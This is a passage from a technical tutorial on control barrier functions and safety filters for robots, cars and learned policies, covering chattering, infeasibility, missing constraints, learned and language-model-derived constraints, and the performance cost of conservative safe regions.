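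Outside the ellipse the mass is moving, so the action affects B again and the filter pushes the mass back. The cycle can then repeat, with the filter switching rapidly between large and small actions, which control engineers call chattering. Chattering can also start near the critical states, where b(x) is small but not zero and even the strongest action meets the condition.

This is hard to avoid with one smooth barrier. In the plane of position and velocity, acceleration moves the state parallel to the velocity axis. At the leftmost and rightmost points of an ellipse, the edge also runs parallel to that axis, so the action has no immediate effect on B. Brunke and colleagues show that any bounded region described by a single smooth barrier has at least one such state on its boundary, provided that the action affects the state in the same way everywhere and the barrier's slope is not zero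 on the boundary. The same holds for the smaller regions nested inside it.

The discrete-time condition from the braking car would reject the outward push, because it tests the next state itself. Brunke and colleagues keep the continuous form because discrete-time barriers often lead to non-convex optimisation problems that are slower to solve.

Their remedy is to use several barriers at once, chosen so that the action always affects at least one of them. A search draws candidate barriers at random, keeps combinations whose shared region lies inside the desired one, checks that some action satisfies every barrier in the combination, and picks the combination with the largest shared region. For the mass, it found two large ellipses centred at velocities of about −1.3 and 1.3. They overlap in a lens with corners near p = −1 and p = 1. The action stops affecting each barrier only at the velocity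 of that barrier's centre, and both velocities lie outside the lens.

Brunke and colleagues ran both filters 10,000 times a second, with a policy that always proposed an acceleration of −1. The single-barrier filter chattered and let the mass leave the ellipse, while the two-barrier filter kept it inside without chattering. At 100 checks a second, the two-barrier filter had no solution with the extra margin that the safety proof requires, but without that margin it still behaved much as before.

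They then tested a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at 60 checks a second. The barriers limited its height and vertical speed, and the drone had to follow a path that left the safe region. With the single barrier, the drone left the region and oscillated, while the pair kept it inside. These are demonstrations on two systems. In the simulation, the repair shrinks the original ellipse to a lens with about four fifths of its area.

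### When the brakes are too weak for the rule

An action can affect the barrier and still be too weak to keep the machine inside its region. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives an example from adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A barrier rule based on the minimum braking distance conflicted with the limits on the car's control, so the quadratic program that chooses the action could have no solution.

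One response is to let the program change how fast the car may approach the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) does this but heavily penalizes changes to the rate, so that it departs from its original value only when the barrier condition conflicts with the control limits. In simulated cruise control starting at 26 and 28 m/s, there was no conflict, and the new filter behaved exactly like the old one. Where the original program had no solution, the new one still did. But adjusting the rate can't give a car more braking power, so a car 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s will crash under any rate.

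The safety index that failed in the tutorial, with n = 2 and k = 5, shows how such a conflict arises from the formula. Its boundary is

d² = 0.12 + 5v.

To stay on this boundary as it approaches the obstacle, the car has to brake at a rate of 2dv/5, which we get by differentiating both sides of the boundary equation, with the distance falling at speed v. The brakes deliver at most 10 m/s².

| Speed | Distance the index requires | Distance needed to stop | Braking needed to stay on the boundary |
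|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 4.5 m | 0.8 m | 7.2 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 7.1 m | 5.0 m | 28 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 8.7 m | 11.3 m | 52 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 10.0 m | 20.0 m | 80 m/s² |

The stopping distances are for continuous time. At 4 m/s, the car can satisfy the index, but the index requires more than five times the necessary distance. From about 5 m/s, the brakes can no longer keep the car on the boundary. A car on the boundary at 10 m/s will break the rule, though it can still stop before the obstacle. Above about 12.6 m/s, the index accepts cars that are certain to crash.

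The design rule from the previous section detects this problem in advance. Its left-hand side, multiplied by the top speed, is the braking needed to stay on the boundary at that speed. For a top speed of 20 m/s, the right-hand side is 10/20 = 0.5. With n = 2 and k = 5, the left-hand side is

2 × (0.12 + 5 × 20)^(1/2) / 5 ≈ 4.0,

eight times too large. With n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, it is

0.5 × (0.12 + 0.23 × 20)^(−1) / 0.23 ≈ 0.46,

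which meets the rule. The first index breaks the design rule for any top speed above about 5 m/s, while the second meets it at every speed.

For most indices, however, the designer has to choose a top speed, and the guarantee holds only up to that speed. The two-second rule, which is the index with n = 1 and k = 2 apart from the small margin σ, is sound up to 20 m/s but far too cautious at low speed. At 30 m/s it accepts a car 60 m from the obstacle, which could stop in 45 m but would have to brake at 15 m/s² to keep to the rule. At 50 m/s it accepts a car at 100 m that needs 125 m to stop. Moving the boundary closer to the obstacle at every speed would therefore recover safe states at low speed but admit more states at high speed from which a collision is unavoidable.

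## Hazards that nobody wrote down as a constraint

The failures so far all involve a machine breaking a written constraint, but a machine can also do damage while satisfying every one. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm carrying an open cup of water above a laptop. The arm hits nothing, so a filter that checks only for collisions allows the motion, although a spill could ruin the laptop. The same path would be harmless if the robot were holding a dry sponge.

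In tests, a person steered a robot arm by remote control around a laptop and some books. When the arm held a cup and had no filter, it violated at least one constraint, including those about water, in 59 per cent of time steps. A collision-only filter reduced this to 42 per cent. With only books on the table, the rate was 70 per cent without a filter and 65 per cent with the collision-only filter.

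### A region that is too small and a list that is too short

Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that it can be hard to write a barrier that expresses the safety people want, and that designers don't know in advance how large the largest safe set is. Both difficulties are reasons to learn barriers from data, but they call for different data. A better calculation or dynamics model can recover safe states that a region leaves out, but neither can add a missing hazard, because both take the constraint function h as given.

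Suppose the designer wrote constraint h₁ and forgot h₂. Any region that is feasible under both constraints is also feasible under h₁ alone, so the maximum feasible region under both lies inside the maximum under h₁. A filter that uses only h₁ classifies the states in the larger region but outside the smaller one as safe, although every policy starting from them eventually violates h₁ or h₂. Enlarging a small region towards the maximum under h₁ can therefore take the machine into these unsafe states.

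Suppose a passenger in the braking car is holding an open cup that spills if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s², and nobody wrote this down as a constraint. The car needs v²/6 metres to stop without a spill. At 20 m/s, that is 67 m instead of 20 m. The table compares three of the earlier barriers in continuous time, again for distances up to 40 m and speeds up to 20 m/s.

| Barrier | Recall under the written constraint | Recall if the cup counts too | Accepted states that must end in a crash or a spill |
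|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 57% | 91% | 0% |
| k = 0.1 | 80% | 100% | 23% |
| k = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 38% |

The barrier with k = 0.2 protected the cup by accident, although it looked far too cautious. A car that coasts to that barrier's boundary can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s². The car has to brake at 10 m/s² at the boundary of the supposedly perfect barrier, which spills the water.

Crude geometry can give the same accidental protection. A single convex shape around an open laptop also covers the wedge of air above the keyboard, which keeps the cup out of that space. Brunke and colleagues fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen. This is more accurate, but a filter that only prevents collisions would then allow the cup above the keyboard.

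### Constraints drawn from a language model

Brunke and colleagues get the missing constraints from the language model GPT-4o. Their system uses 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements to build a 3D map, divides the map into objects, and labels each object from a fixed list of categories. It then asks GPT-4o about one object and one spatial relation at a time, for example whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. The twelve possible relations include "above", "under" and "around". The system repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the robot arm should move more cautiously near an object and whether the arm may rotate what it is holding.

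The program turns each "unsafe" answer into a barrier. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a rounded box around both sets of points. A function g(x) equals 1 on the surface of this box and is larger outside it, so the barrier is

B(x) = 1 − g(x).

A quadratic program then finds the permitted joint velocities closest to the proposed ones, 45 times a second. If GPT-4o's answers indicate a need for caution, the program lowers the limit on how fast B can rise. In one demonstration, the limit fell from B² to B²/4. However, the program only penalises rotating the cup, so the filter does not strictly prevent tilting.

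With this filter, the arm violated no constraint in any of 40 runs. But the researchers counted only violations of constraints that the filter enforced. Any hazard that GPT-4o missed would have been absent from both the filter and the count.

Brunke and colleagues tested this separately by comparing GPT-4o's answers with their own list of more than 50 constraints. When they asked for all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found 78 per cent of the list, and only 29 per cent of its proposals were correct. When they asked one question per relation, it found 99 per cent of the list, and 60 per cent of its proposals were correct. They had adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so GPT-4o may do less well in an unfamiliar room. If two in five proposed constraints are unnecessary, the filter will again exclude safe states.

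People still supply the categories, the relations, the examples in the prompt and a description of the scene. If the system mislabels an object, or a danger doesn't fit any of the twelve relations, the filter may have no barrier for the resulting hazard. *From Words to Safety* (2025) gives some of this work to the user of a mobile robot, who states constraints in ordinary language, and a language model fits them into predefined templates. This suits preferences that a designer could not anticipate, but the user still has to think of the hazard first.

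### Failures that people label in images

Some failures are easy to recognise but almost impossible to write as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles, a small round sweet. Whether any fall out depends on how the bag bends and where the sweets lie inside it, which the cameras can't show. But anyone can see in a picture that they have spilled. The researchers built a filter from such pictures in four steps:

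1. They recorded 1,300 runs of the arm: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 in which a person spilled the sweets.
2. They trained a world model on these runs. It converts each camera image into a set of numbers, called a latent, and predicts the next latent from the present one and the action.
3. They labelled the images with visible spills by hand and trained a classifier to recognise a spill from the latent.
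4. They used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the reachability value function, with the classifier's output as the constraint.

The filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is too close to failure, a learned safety policy takes over.

The fourth step lets the filter identify unsafe states before a failure occurs. In a simulated task with blocks that must not fall over, the value function classified the state as unsafe at time step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier detected a failure only at time step 28, when they had fallen.

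Nakamura and colleagues could compute which states were actually safe for a simulated car steering around a round obstacle. Their image-based filter wrongly accepted 0.3 per cent of all states and wrongly rejected 2.1 per cent. When they omitted right turns from the training data, the filter also rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right.

On the real arm, a deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the world model's predictions did not generalise to bags that move differently.

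This approach replaces a formula with labels, but the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. The training data must therefore contain some unsafe behaviour, such as spilling the sweets. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can make wrong predictions where it lacks data, for instance if it has never seen the robot enter a failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes checking the predictions against what happens as the robot runs. When the errors grow, the filter considers a wider set of possible latents and judges safety by the worst of them.

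*AnySafe* (2025) makes the constraint adjustable. A user shows the robot an image of what to avoid, and the filter treats latents similar enough to that image's as failures. A calibrated threshold sets how similar they must be, so an error in the threshold makes the failure set too large or too small.

Labels can't help much if the sensors miss the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and a colour camera, but failed in 85 per cent of trials with the colour camera alone.

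Ordinary accuracy figures partly hid this problem. A simple classifier that used only colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, mostly because safe images were far more common than unsafe ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the two kinds equal weight, the figure fell to 63 per cent. They estimated that the colour camera removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80 per cent for the infrared camera. One of their remedies is to train with infrared images even if the robot will later have only a colour camera. This made the arm safer but more conservative.

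Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain that a filter can be conservative because a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent. The filter has to treat them alike, so it must either allow a hazard or reject a safe action. To measure this effect, they group recorded actions into cells with similar latents and similar actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share to avoid every recorded hazard. If 150 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, the filter must reject at least 15 per cent of the safe actions.

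A trained classifier can do better inside a cell, but it can't separate cases with identical latents and actions. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task, all calibrated to the same limit on the probability of accepting a hazard. The best one left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels. It had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. But the calibration covers only the kinds of failure included in the labels, so a harmful outcome that the labels class as safe would lower neither score.

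*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to language-model agents, which act through text. In a simulated driving task, the filter reads a written description of the scene and chooses a steering action when it predicts an unavoidable failure. When the filter drove throughout, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. People still write the constraints by hand. In the driving task, the constraint is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In a shopping task, it is the budget minus the total in the cart, so an agent could stay within budget and still buy something harmful. The approach also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably.

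### Constraints inferred from what experts avoid

A constraint can be inferred from demonstrations without anyone labelling failures. If an expert passes up a faster route, that route may contain a hazard. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) treats this as recovering an unknown unsafe set. People still specify the cost function that each demonstration was meant to minimise and choose the features used to describe the constraint. If the cost function is wrong, the method can produce a safety constraint from what was only the expert's preference.

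*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that alternates between two steps. The first step trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current estimate of the constraint allows, and the second revises the estimate to penalise states that this policy visits and the expert does not.

They prove that, under ideal conditions, the method finds the states from which failure is inevitable rather than the hazard itself. A good driver never enters a state from which a collision is certain, so the demonstrations look the same whether the driver's rule is "do not hit the obstacle" or "keep your stopping distance". The learned constraint excludes everything outside the maximum feasible region for the demonstrator's machine.

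This makes the constraint hard to transfer. A car that can brake twice as hard as the demonstrator's would have to keep twice the distance it needs. For a car with weaker brakes, the learned boundary is too permissive to use as a feasible region without further calculation.

The proof also assumes that the expert visits every safe state with some probability. Qadri and colleagues tested the method with about 200 simulated demonstrations around a circular obstacle, and the learned sets roughly matched the true ones. They attribute the errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly. A state that no expert visited may be dangerous, or it may just not have been on the way to any goal. Demonstrations in which the arm carries only a dry sponge would give no reason to keep water away from the laptop.

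Qadri and colleagues suggest separating the hazard from the machine's limits by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. A car with better brakes can safely enter some states that a car with worse brakes must avoid, so this method would remove those states and keep the obstacle. They leave testing this to future work.

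## What a small feasible zone costs in performance, and the case for keeping it small

If the constraint covers every hazard and every state in the zone has a safe future, leaving out other safe states does not make the policy less safe, so any objection to a small zone must be about performance. The usual assumption that a policy with a larger zone will perform better is only partly true.

Let J(Z) be the highest return, or total reward, that any policy can earn without leaving the feasible zone Z. If Z₁ lies inside Z₂, every policy that stays in Z₁ also stays in Z₂, so J(Z₁) ≤ J(Z₂), and enlarging a zone never lowers the best attainable return. It raises that return only if the best policy for the larger zone would leave the smaller one at some point when started from the task's starting states.

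### The cost depends on the task

Suppose the braking car starts 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and has to get within 1 m of it as quickly as possible. With the maximum feasible region, the car coasts for one second and then brakes fully. The table compares this with two smaller regions. It treats time as continuous and assumes the filter allows every action that keeps the car in the region.

| Region | Recall | Time to get within 1 m |
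|---|---|---|
| d ≥ v²/20 | 100% | 2.6 s |
| d ≥ v²/10 | 80% | 3.4 s |
| d ≥ 2v | 60% | 7.4 s |

Now suppose the car starts 100 m from the obstacle and has to stop at a line 40 m before it. The fastest way is to coast until the car is 60 m from the obstacle and then brake fully. All three regions contain this whole trajectory, so none of them adds any time. The two-second rule therefore nearly triples the time for the earlier task but doesn't affect this one, although its recall is 60 per cent in both.

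### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the return at all. It compares two problems. In the first, the policy may choose only safe actions, those certain to lead to a state in the maximum feasible region. In the second, the policy may propose any action u in state x, and a filter φ turns it into the action φ(x, u). Both problems discount future rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step of delay.

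The theorem requires a perfect filter, which has two properties:

- φ(x, u) is always a safe action;
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

It also assumes that every training run starts in the maximum feasible region, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, training is safe whatever actions the policy proposes. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered problem. An optimal policy for the filtered problem, when run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never violates the constraint.

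The last claim follows from comparing the highest return V(x) obtainable from each state. When the policy may choose only safe actions,

V(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where r is the reward and E is the average over possible next states. In the filtered problem, the maximum runs over all proposals, but φ(x, u) replaces u in the reward and in the dynamics. As u runs through all possible proposals, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore equal, and since each equation has only one solution, so are the two values of V.

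A conservative filter φ(x, u) can output only some of the safe actions. The maximum is then taken over fewer actions, so the best filtered return can be lower than the best safe return. The other two claims still hold as long as the filter keeps the machine in a feasible region. Training can therefore be safe and converge smoothly but still end with a worse policy than necessary, and the learning curve will not show the shortfall.

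Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive set may hurt performance, but their theorem does not quantify the loss. They say their result covers any "sufficiently permissive" filter, although the proof covers only a perfect one. The argument about trajectories shows that even an imperfect filter, if valid, does not reduce long-run performance as long as it passes every action that the best safe policy would take along trajectories from the starting states.

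They tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one, a car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square. They tested two filters, both of which used a learned safety policy as a fallback. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action if the car came to a stop without a violation.

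The rollout filter allowed no violations in five training runs of 100,000 steps on the goal task and five of 150,000 steps on the circle task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two baselines that had no filter. Both filtered policies achieved returns at least as high as the baselines did, and on the circle task the return was clearly higher and learning was faster with the rollout filter. These violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which began after the safety policy had trained for 2 million steps in the simulator.

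The rollout filter refuses any action from which its own fallback cannot stop in time, so its zone can be smaller than the maximum feasible zone. The filter did not reduce performance, which suggests that these tasks do not need the maximum zone. But Oh and colleagues did not include a hand-written filter, so their experiments do not show how much a much smaller zone would reduce performance.

The theorem also extends to games. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two players both use perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. The proof relies on the filter leaving every safe action unchanged, so it doesn't cover a conservative filter, which can block a safe move that would counter an opponent's tactic. In simulated games between four-legged robots, the paper's learned filter helped the policy beat eight other safe learning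 methods.

### What hand-written rules cost in experiments

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares a hand-written rule with an exact barrier. The first system it tests is a mass on a line that must stay between positions −1 and 1 and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. The reward draws the mass towards positions −2 and 2, so the best safe policy goes to the edge and stops there. The hand-written rule assumes the mass can change its velocity instantly, and limits its speed towards the edge to α times its distance from the edge. With α = 0.5, this is the two-second rule.

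| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal control, calculated by formula | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained with the exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| Policy trained with the hand-written rule, α = 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained with the hand-written rule, α = 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

The cautious rule made the return about 10 per cent worse than the exact barrier did. This is the clearest measurement of how much a hand-written zone reduces performance, since both policies were trained with the same learning algorithm. But the reward pulls the mass directly against the constraint, which makes the loss larger than it would be in many tasks. Loosening the rule to α = 3 made every run unsafe. A mass on the rule's boundary has to brake at αv, so with α = 3 its brakes are strong enough only up to a speed of one third.

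FAITH itself learns its filter without a model of the dynamics. One neural network estimates Q(x, u), the reachability value function (the worst constraint value ahead) with u as the first action. An action is safe when Q ≤ 0. A second network, the filter, takes the proposed action u and learns to output an action w that minimises

‖w − u‖² + λ max{0, Q(x, w) + δ},

where δ is a small margin and λ is a large weight. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter in place.

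The formula also covers states where no action is safe. An ordinary filter that looks for the nearest safe action cannot return one there. In FAITH the second term is then positive for every action, so with a large λ the filter chooses an action whose predicted violation is close to the smallest possible. If training minimised the formula exactly, the predicted violation would exceed that minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two actions.

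Zhang and colleagues then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints near an area it must not enter, such as the space around a person. In one task the robot followed walking commands, and in the other it was also pushed. The hand-written rule limited the robot's commanded velocity towards the area, treating its body as a circle with a radius of 0.40 m. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Push: safe runs | Push: return |
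|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Hand-written rule, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Hand-written rule, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Hand-written rule, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Hand-written rule, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return, compared with 90 per cent for the best equally safe hand-written rule. With α = 1, the hand-written rule had practically the same return as FAITH but about 12 unsafe runs, compared with FAITH's 2. Even α = 0, which forbids any command towards the area, kept 86 per cent of the return. The zone alone does not explain these differences, because the hand-written rules corrected a policy that had trained without them.

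After a push, FAITH was safe in slightly more runs than any other controller but scored about a third lower than the hand-written rules. It often let the robot fall away from the protected area instead of keeping it balanced, because only entering the area counted as unsafe. In runs where every controller failed, the robot entered the area least deeply under FAITH, at 0.153 on average compared with 0.165 under the best hand-written rule, though this difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

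### Losses that a larger zone would not recover

Zhang and colleagues also argue that minimal intervention is short-sighted, because the smallest correction at each step need not give the best return over a whole run. Suppose a car is 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its policy always coasts because braking incurs a penalty at each step equal to the square of the deceleration. In the tutorial's 0.1 s steps, a minimal filter with the maximum feasible region lets the car coast until it is 21 m away, then brakes at 10 m/s² for 20 steps, for a total penalty of 2,000. Braking at 5 m/s² from the start takes 40 steps, but the total penalty is only 1,000. The feasible region is the same in both cases, so its size doesn't explain the difference.

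A filter can look ahead without enlarging its zone. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network W(x) to estimate the total correction that a policy will still need from each state, measured as a sum of squares. Their filter can correct a safe action early if W predicts that this will prevent larger corrections later. It penalises an action when

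W(x′) − W(x) + ‖u − u_proposed‖²

exceeds a small tolerance. The barrier remains a strict limit, so errors in W can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe. In simulated flights past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting states, the filter reduced the average total correction by about half. Smaller corrections do not guarantee a higher task return, but some of the interference that people blame on a small zone evidently comes from how the filter chooses its corrections.

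Another solution is to train the policy with the filter, so that the policy learns what the filter will do. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter but applied it afterwards, the return in a circle task like the one in Safety Gymnasium fell from 19.2 to 9.0. The return for the mass on a line fell from −220.6 to −230.5, about half the loss caused by the cautious hand-written rule.

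Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with a drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use. Their filter predicted 20 steps ahead. They also penalised corrections during training and started every run from a state the filter could keep safe.

| Training in simulation | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
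|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Without the filter, violations penalised | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| With the filter | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered performance by 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of them, so the constraint and the filter's caution together explain at most the remaining 8. Most of the loss came from using a policy that had not been trained with the filter's corrections. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return by 20 per cent, from 263.5 to 316.1. Its advantage over training with penalties for violations was much smaller, about 2 per cent in simulation and 1.4 per cent on the real drone.

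A mismatch between policy and filter can also make a system stop before it reaches its target. In an example from the 2026 paper *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, an initial controller had to bring a simulated system to a target inside a disk. Adding a filter created two unwanted resting points on the disk's edge, and the system settled at one of them from a range of starting states. After the controller was trained together with the filter, every run reached the target.

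The drawback is that the policy comes to depend on the filter, as the drop in the drone's result from 214.1 to 31.2 shows. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence in a navigation task. A policy trained with a filter reached the goal in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 test environments with the filter on, but in only 38.7 per cent without it. Adding a reward for proposing safe actions raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7 per cent.

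For a policy that nobody retrains, *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on the lost return:

loss ≤ √2 γ ε √D / (1 − γ)².

Here D is the largest change the filter makes to the policy's action probabilities in any state, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε is the most that one action can gain or lose relative to the policy's average. The bound is too loose to estimate how much a small zone reduces performance. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the maximum loss it gives is 14,000√D. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.00005.

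### The case for keeping the zone small

Hand-written rules are easy to audit. For example, one line of algebra shows that a car's brakes can keep it within the two-second rule at speeds up to 20 m/s. Learned filters can't be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FAITH has no formal guarantee of safety, and the value-based filter in Safety Gymnasium let some violations through.

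However, a proof by hand is only as reliable as the model it assumes. The rule that failed in every run with α = 3 is provably safe for a mass that can change its velocity instantly. Designers often simplify a machine in this way to make the proof possible, and then have to choose a cautious α to compensate for the simplification.

Simple rules also run quickly. Yang, Werner and colleagues compute their filter with a single formula, as Dalal and colleagues do, which let them train in 4,096 simulated environments at once. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' predictive filter made each training step in simulation about five times slower. But FAITH is also fast, because its filter needs only one pass through a network. It was 18 times faster than a search over 1,025 sampled actions.

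The strongest reason for caution is that real machines differ from their models. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far the drone's next state was from the predicted one. The largest error was 0.0205 in simulation and 0.1267 in the real-drone experiments, although the two used different models and time steps. Because the real data contained many outliers, they set the filter's margin to 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. This was smaller than the largest error they had measured, so extra slack in the safe region would have been useful.

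Sensors also introduce errors. Yang, Werner and colleagues say that noisy estimates of the robot's state make it harder to run filters on real humanoids, and they deployed their robot without a filter.

Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, defends caution on theoretical grounds. Like Zhang and colleagues, he calls the standard minimal filter myopic, but he concludes that it should intervene more strongly. For example, a point at x = −1 must stay at or below 0, and its proposed velocity is 3. A standard filter with the condition u ≤ −x reduces the velocity to 1. Krstic doubles the correction, so the velocity becomes −1 and the point moves away from the boundary.

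Krstic proves that this doubled correction is optimal over unlimited time. But he derives the quantity it optimises from the filter itself, and that quantity rewards distance from the boundary as well as closeness to the proposed action. The proof therefore shows that a cautious filter can be consistent with a sensible long-run goal, but not that every designer should adopt that goal. The approach is most appealing in practice when nobody knows an upper limit on the disturbances. For that case, he designs filters that keep any violation in proportion to the size of the disturbance.

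### Slack in the wrong place

These arguments justify having some slack, but a formula chosen for its simplicity may not put it where the errors are. Suppose the car's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.5 m, its brakes respond 0.2 s late, and they may deliver only 8 m/s² instead of 10. To be sure of stopping, the car needs

d ≥ 0.5 + 0.2v + v²/16.

The table compares the extra distance these errors require, beyond the ideal v²/20, with the extra distance in the two-second rule.

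| Speed | Extra distance needed | Extra distance in the two-second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.9 m | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.8 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 9.5 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 17.8 m | 15 m |

At 2 and 10 m/s, the two-second rule has about four times the slack it needs. But it has too little at 30 m/s, and also below about 0.3 m/s, where sensor error makes up most of the distance the car needs. The formula with a separate term for each error has a recall of about 88 per cent over the usual range of states, against 60 per cent for the two-second rule. It is still written by hand, quick to compute and easy to audit, so a designer can get a larger region without giving up those advantages.

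This works only for errors that somebody has identified and measured. The two-second rule may also protect against others. At 20 m/s, the 40 m gap it requires would still be enough if ice halved the braking, just as an overcautious barrier happened to protect the open cup. A designer who wants that protection can add it as another term with a stated size, which other engineers can question and reduce if later measurements justify it.

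## Computing the largest feasible region when the dynamics are known

The dynamics model f and the constraint function h determine the maximum feasible region, so a designer who knows both can find it without new measurements. For most machines, the region has no formula as simple as the braking car's, but a computer can find it by working backwards from the states that violate the constraint.

### The reachability recursion

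The reachability value function F(x) gives the worst constraint value under the safest policy. That value occurs either now or later, so

F(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of F(x′) }, where x′ = f(x, u).

The computer starts with F = h and applies the right-hand side to every state in repeated passes. After k passes, F(x) is the highest value h reaches within the next k steps under the policy that keeps that value lowest. When a pass no longer changes F, the states with F(x) ≤ 0 form the maximum feasible region.

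We can do this by hand for a simplified braking car with whole-number distances d from 0 to 12 and speeds v from 0 to 3, which gives 52 states. The car moves v units in each step, so d′ = d − v, and it either coasts (v′ = v) or brakes (v′ = v − 1). A parked car stays parked. As before, h(x) = −d. The table gives the shortest distance accepted at each speed.

| Passes | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | States accepted |
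|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 46 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 43 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 42 |

A fourth pass changes nothing, so the maximum feasible region has 42 states. A car at distance 5 and speed 3 shows why three passes are necessary. Its value starts at −5 and rises to −2, then 0, then 1. Even if the car brakes at every step, it moves 3, 2 and 1 units and ends up one unit past the obstacle on the third step.

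By comparison, the hand-written rule d ≥ 4v keeps only 28 of the 42 states, a recall of 67 per cent. It is sound, because a car that obeys it can always brake and go on obeying it. The less steep line d ≥ 2.5v is also sound and keeps 36. No sound straight line through the origin keeps all 42.

The computed region also shows which actions are safe. The car is moving in 29 of the 42 states. It can safely coast in 23 of those 29 and must brake in the other six. A filter that kept the car within d ≥ 4v would allow coasting in only 11.

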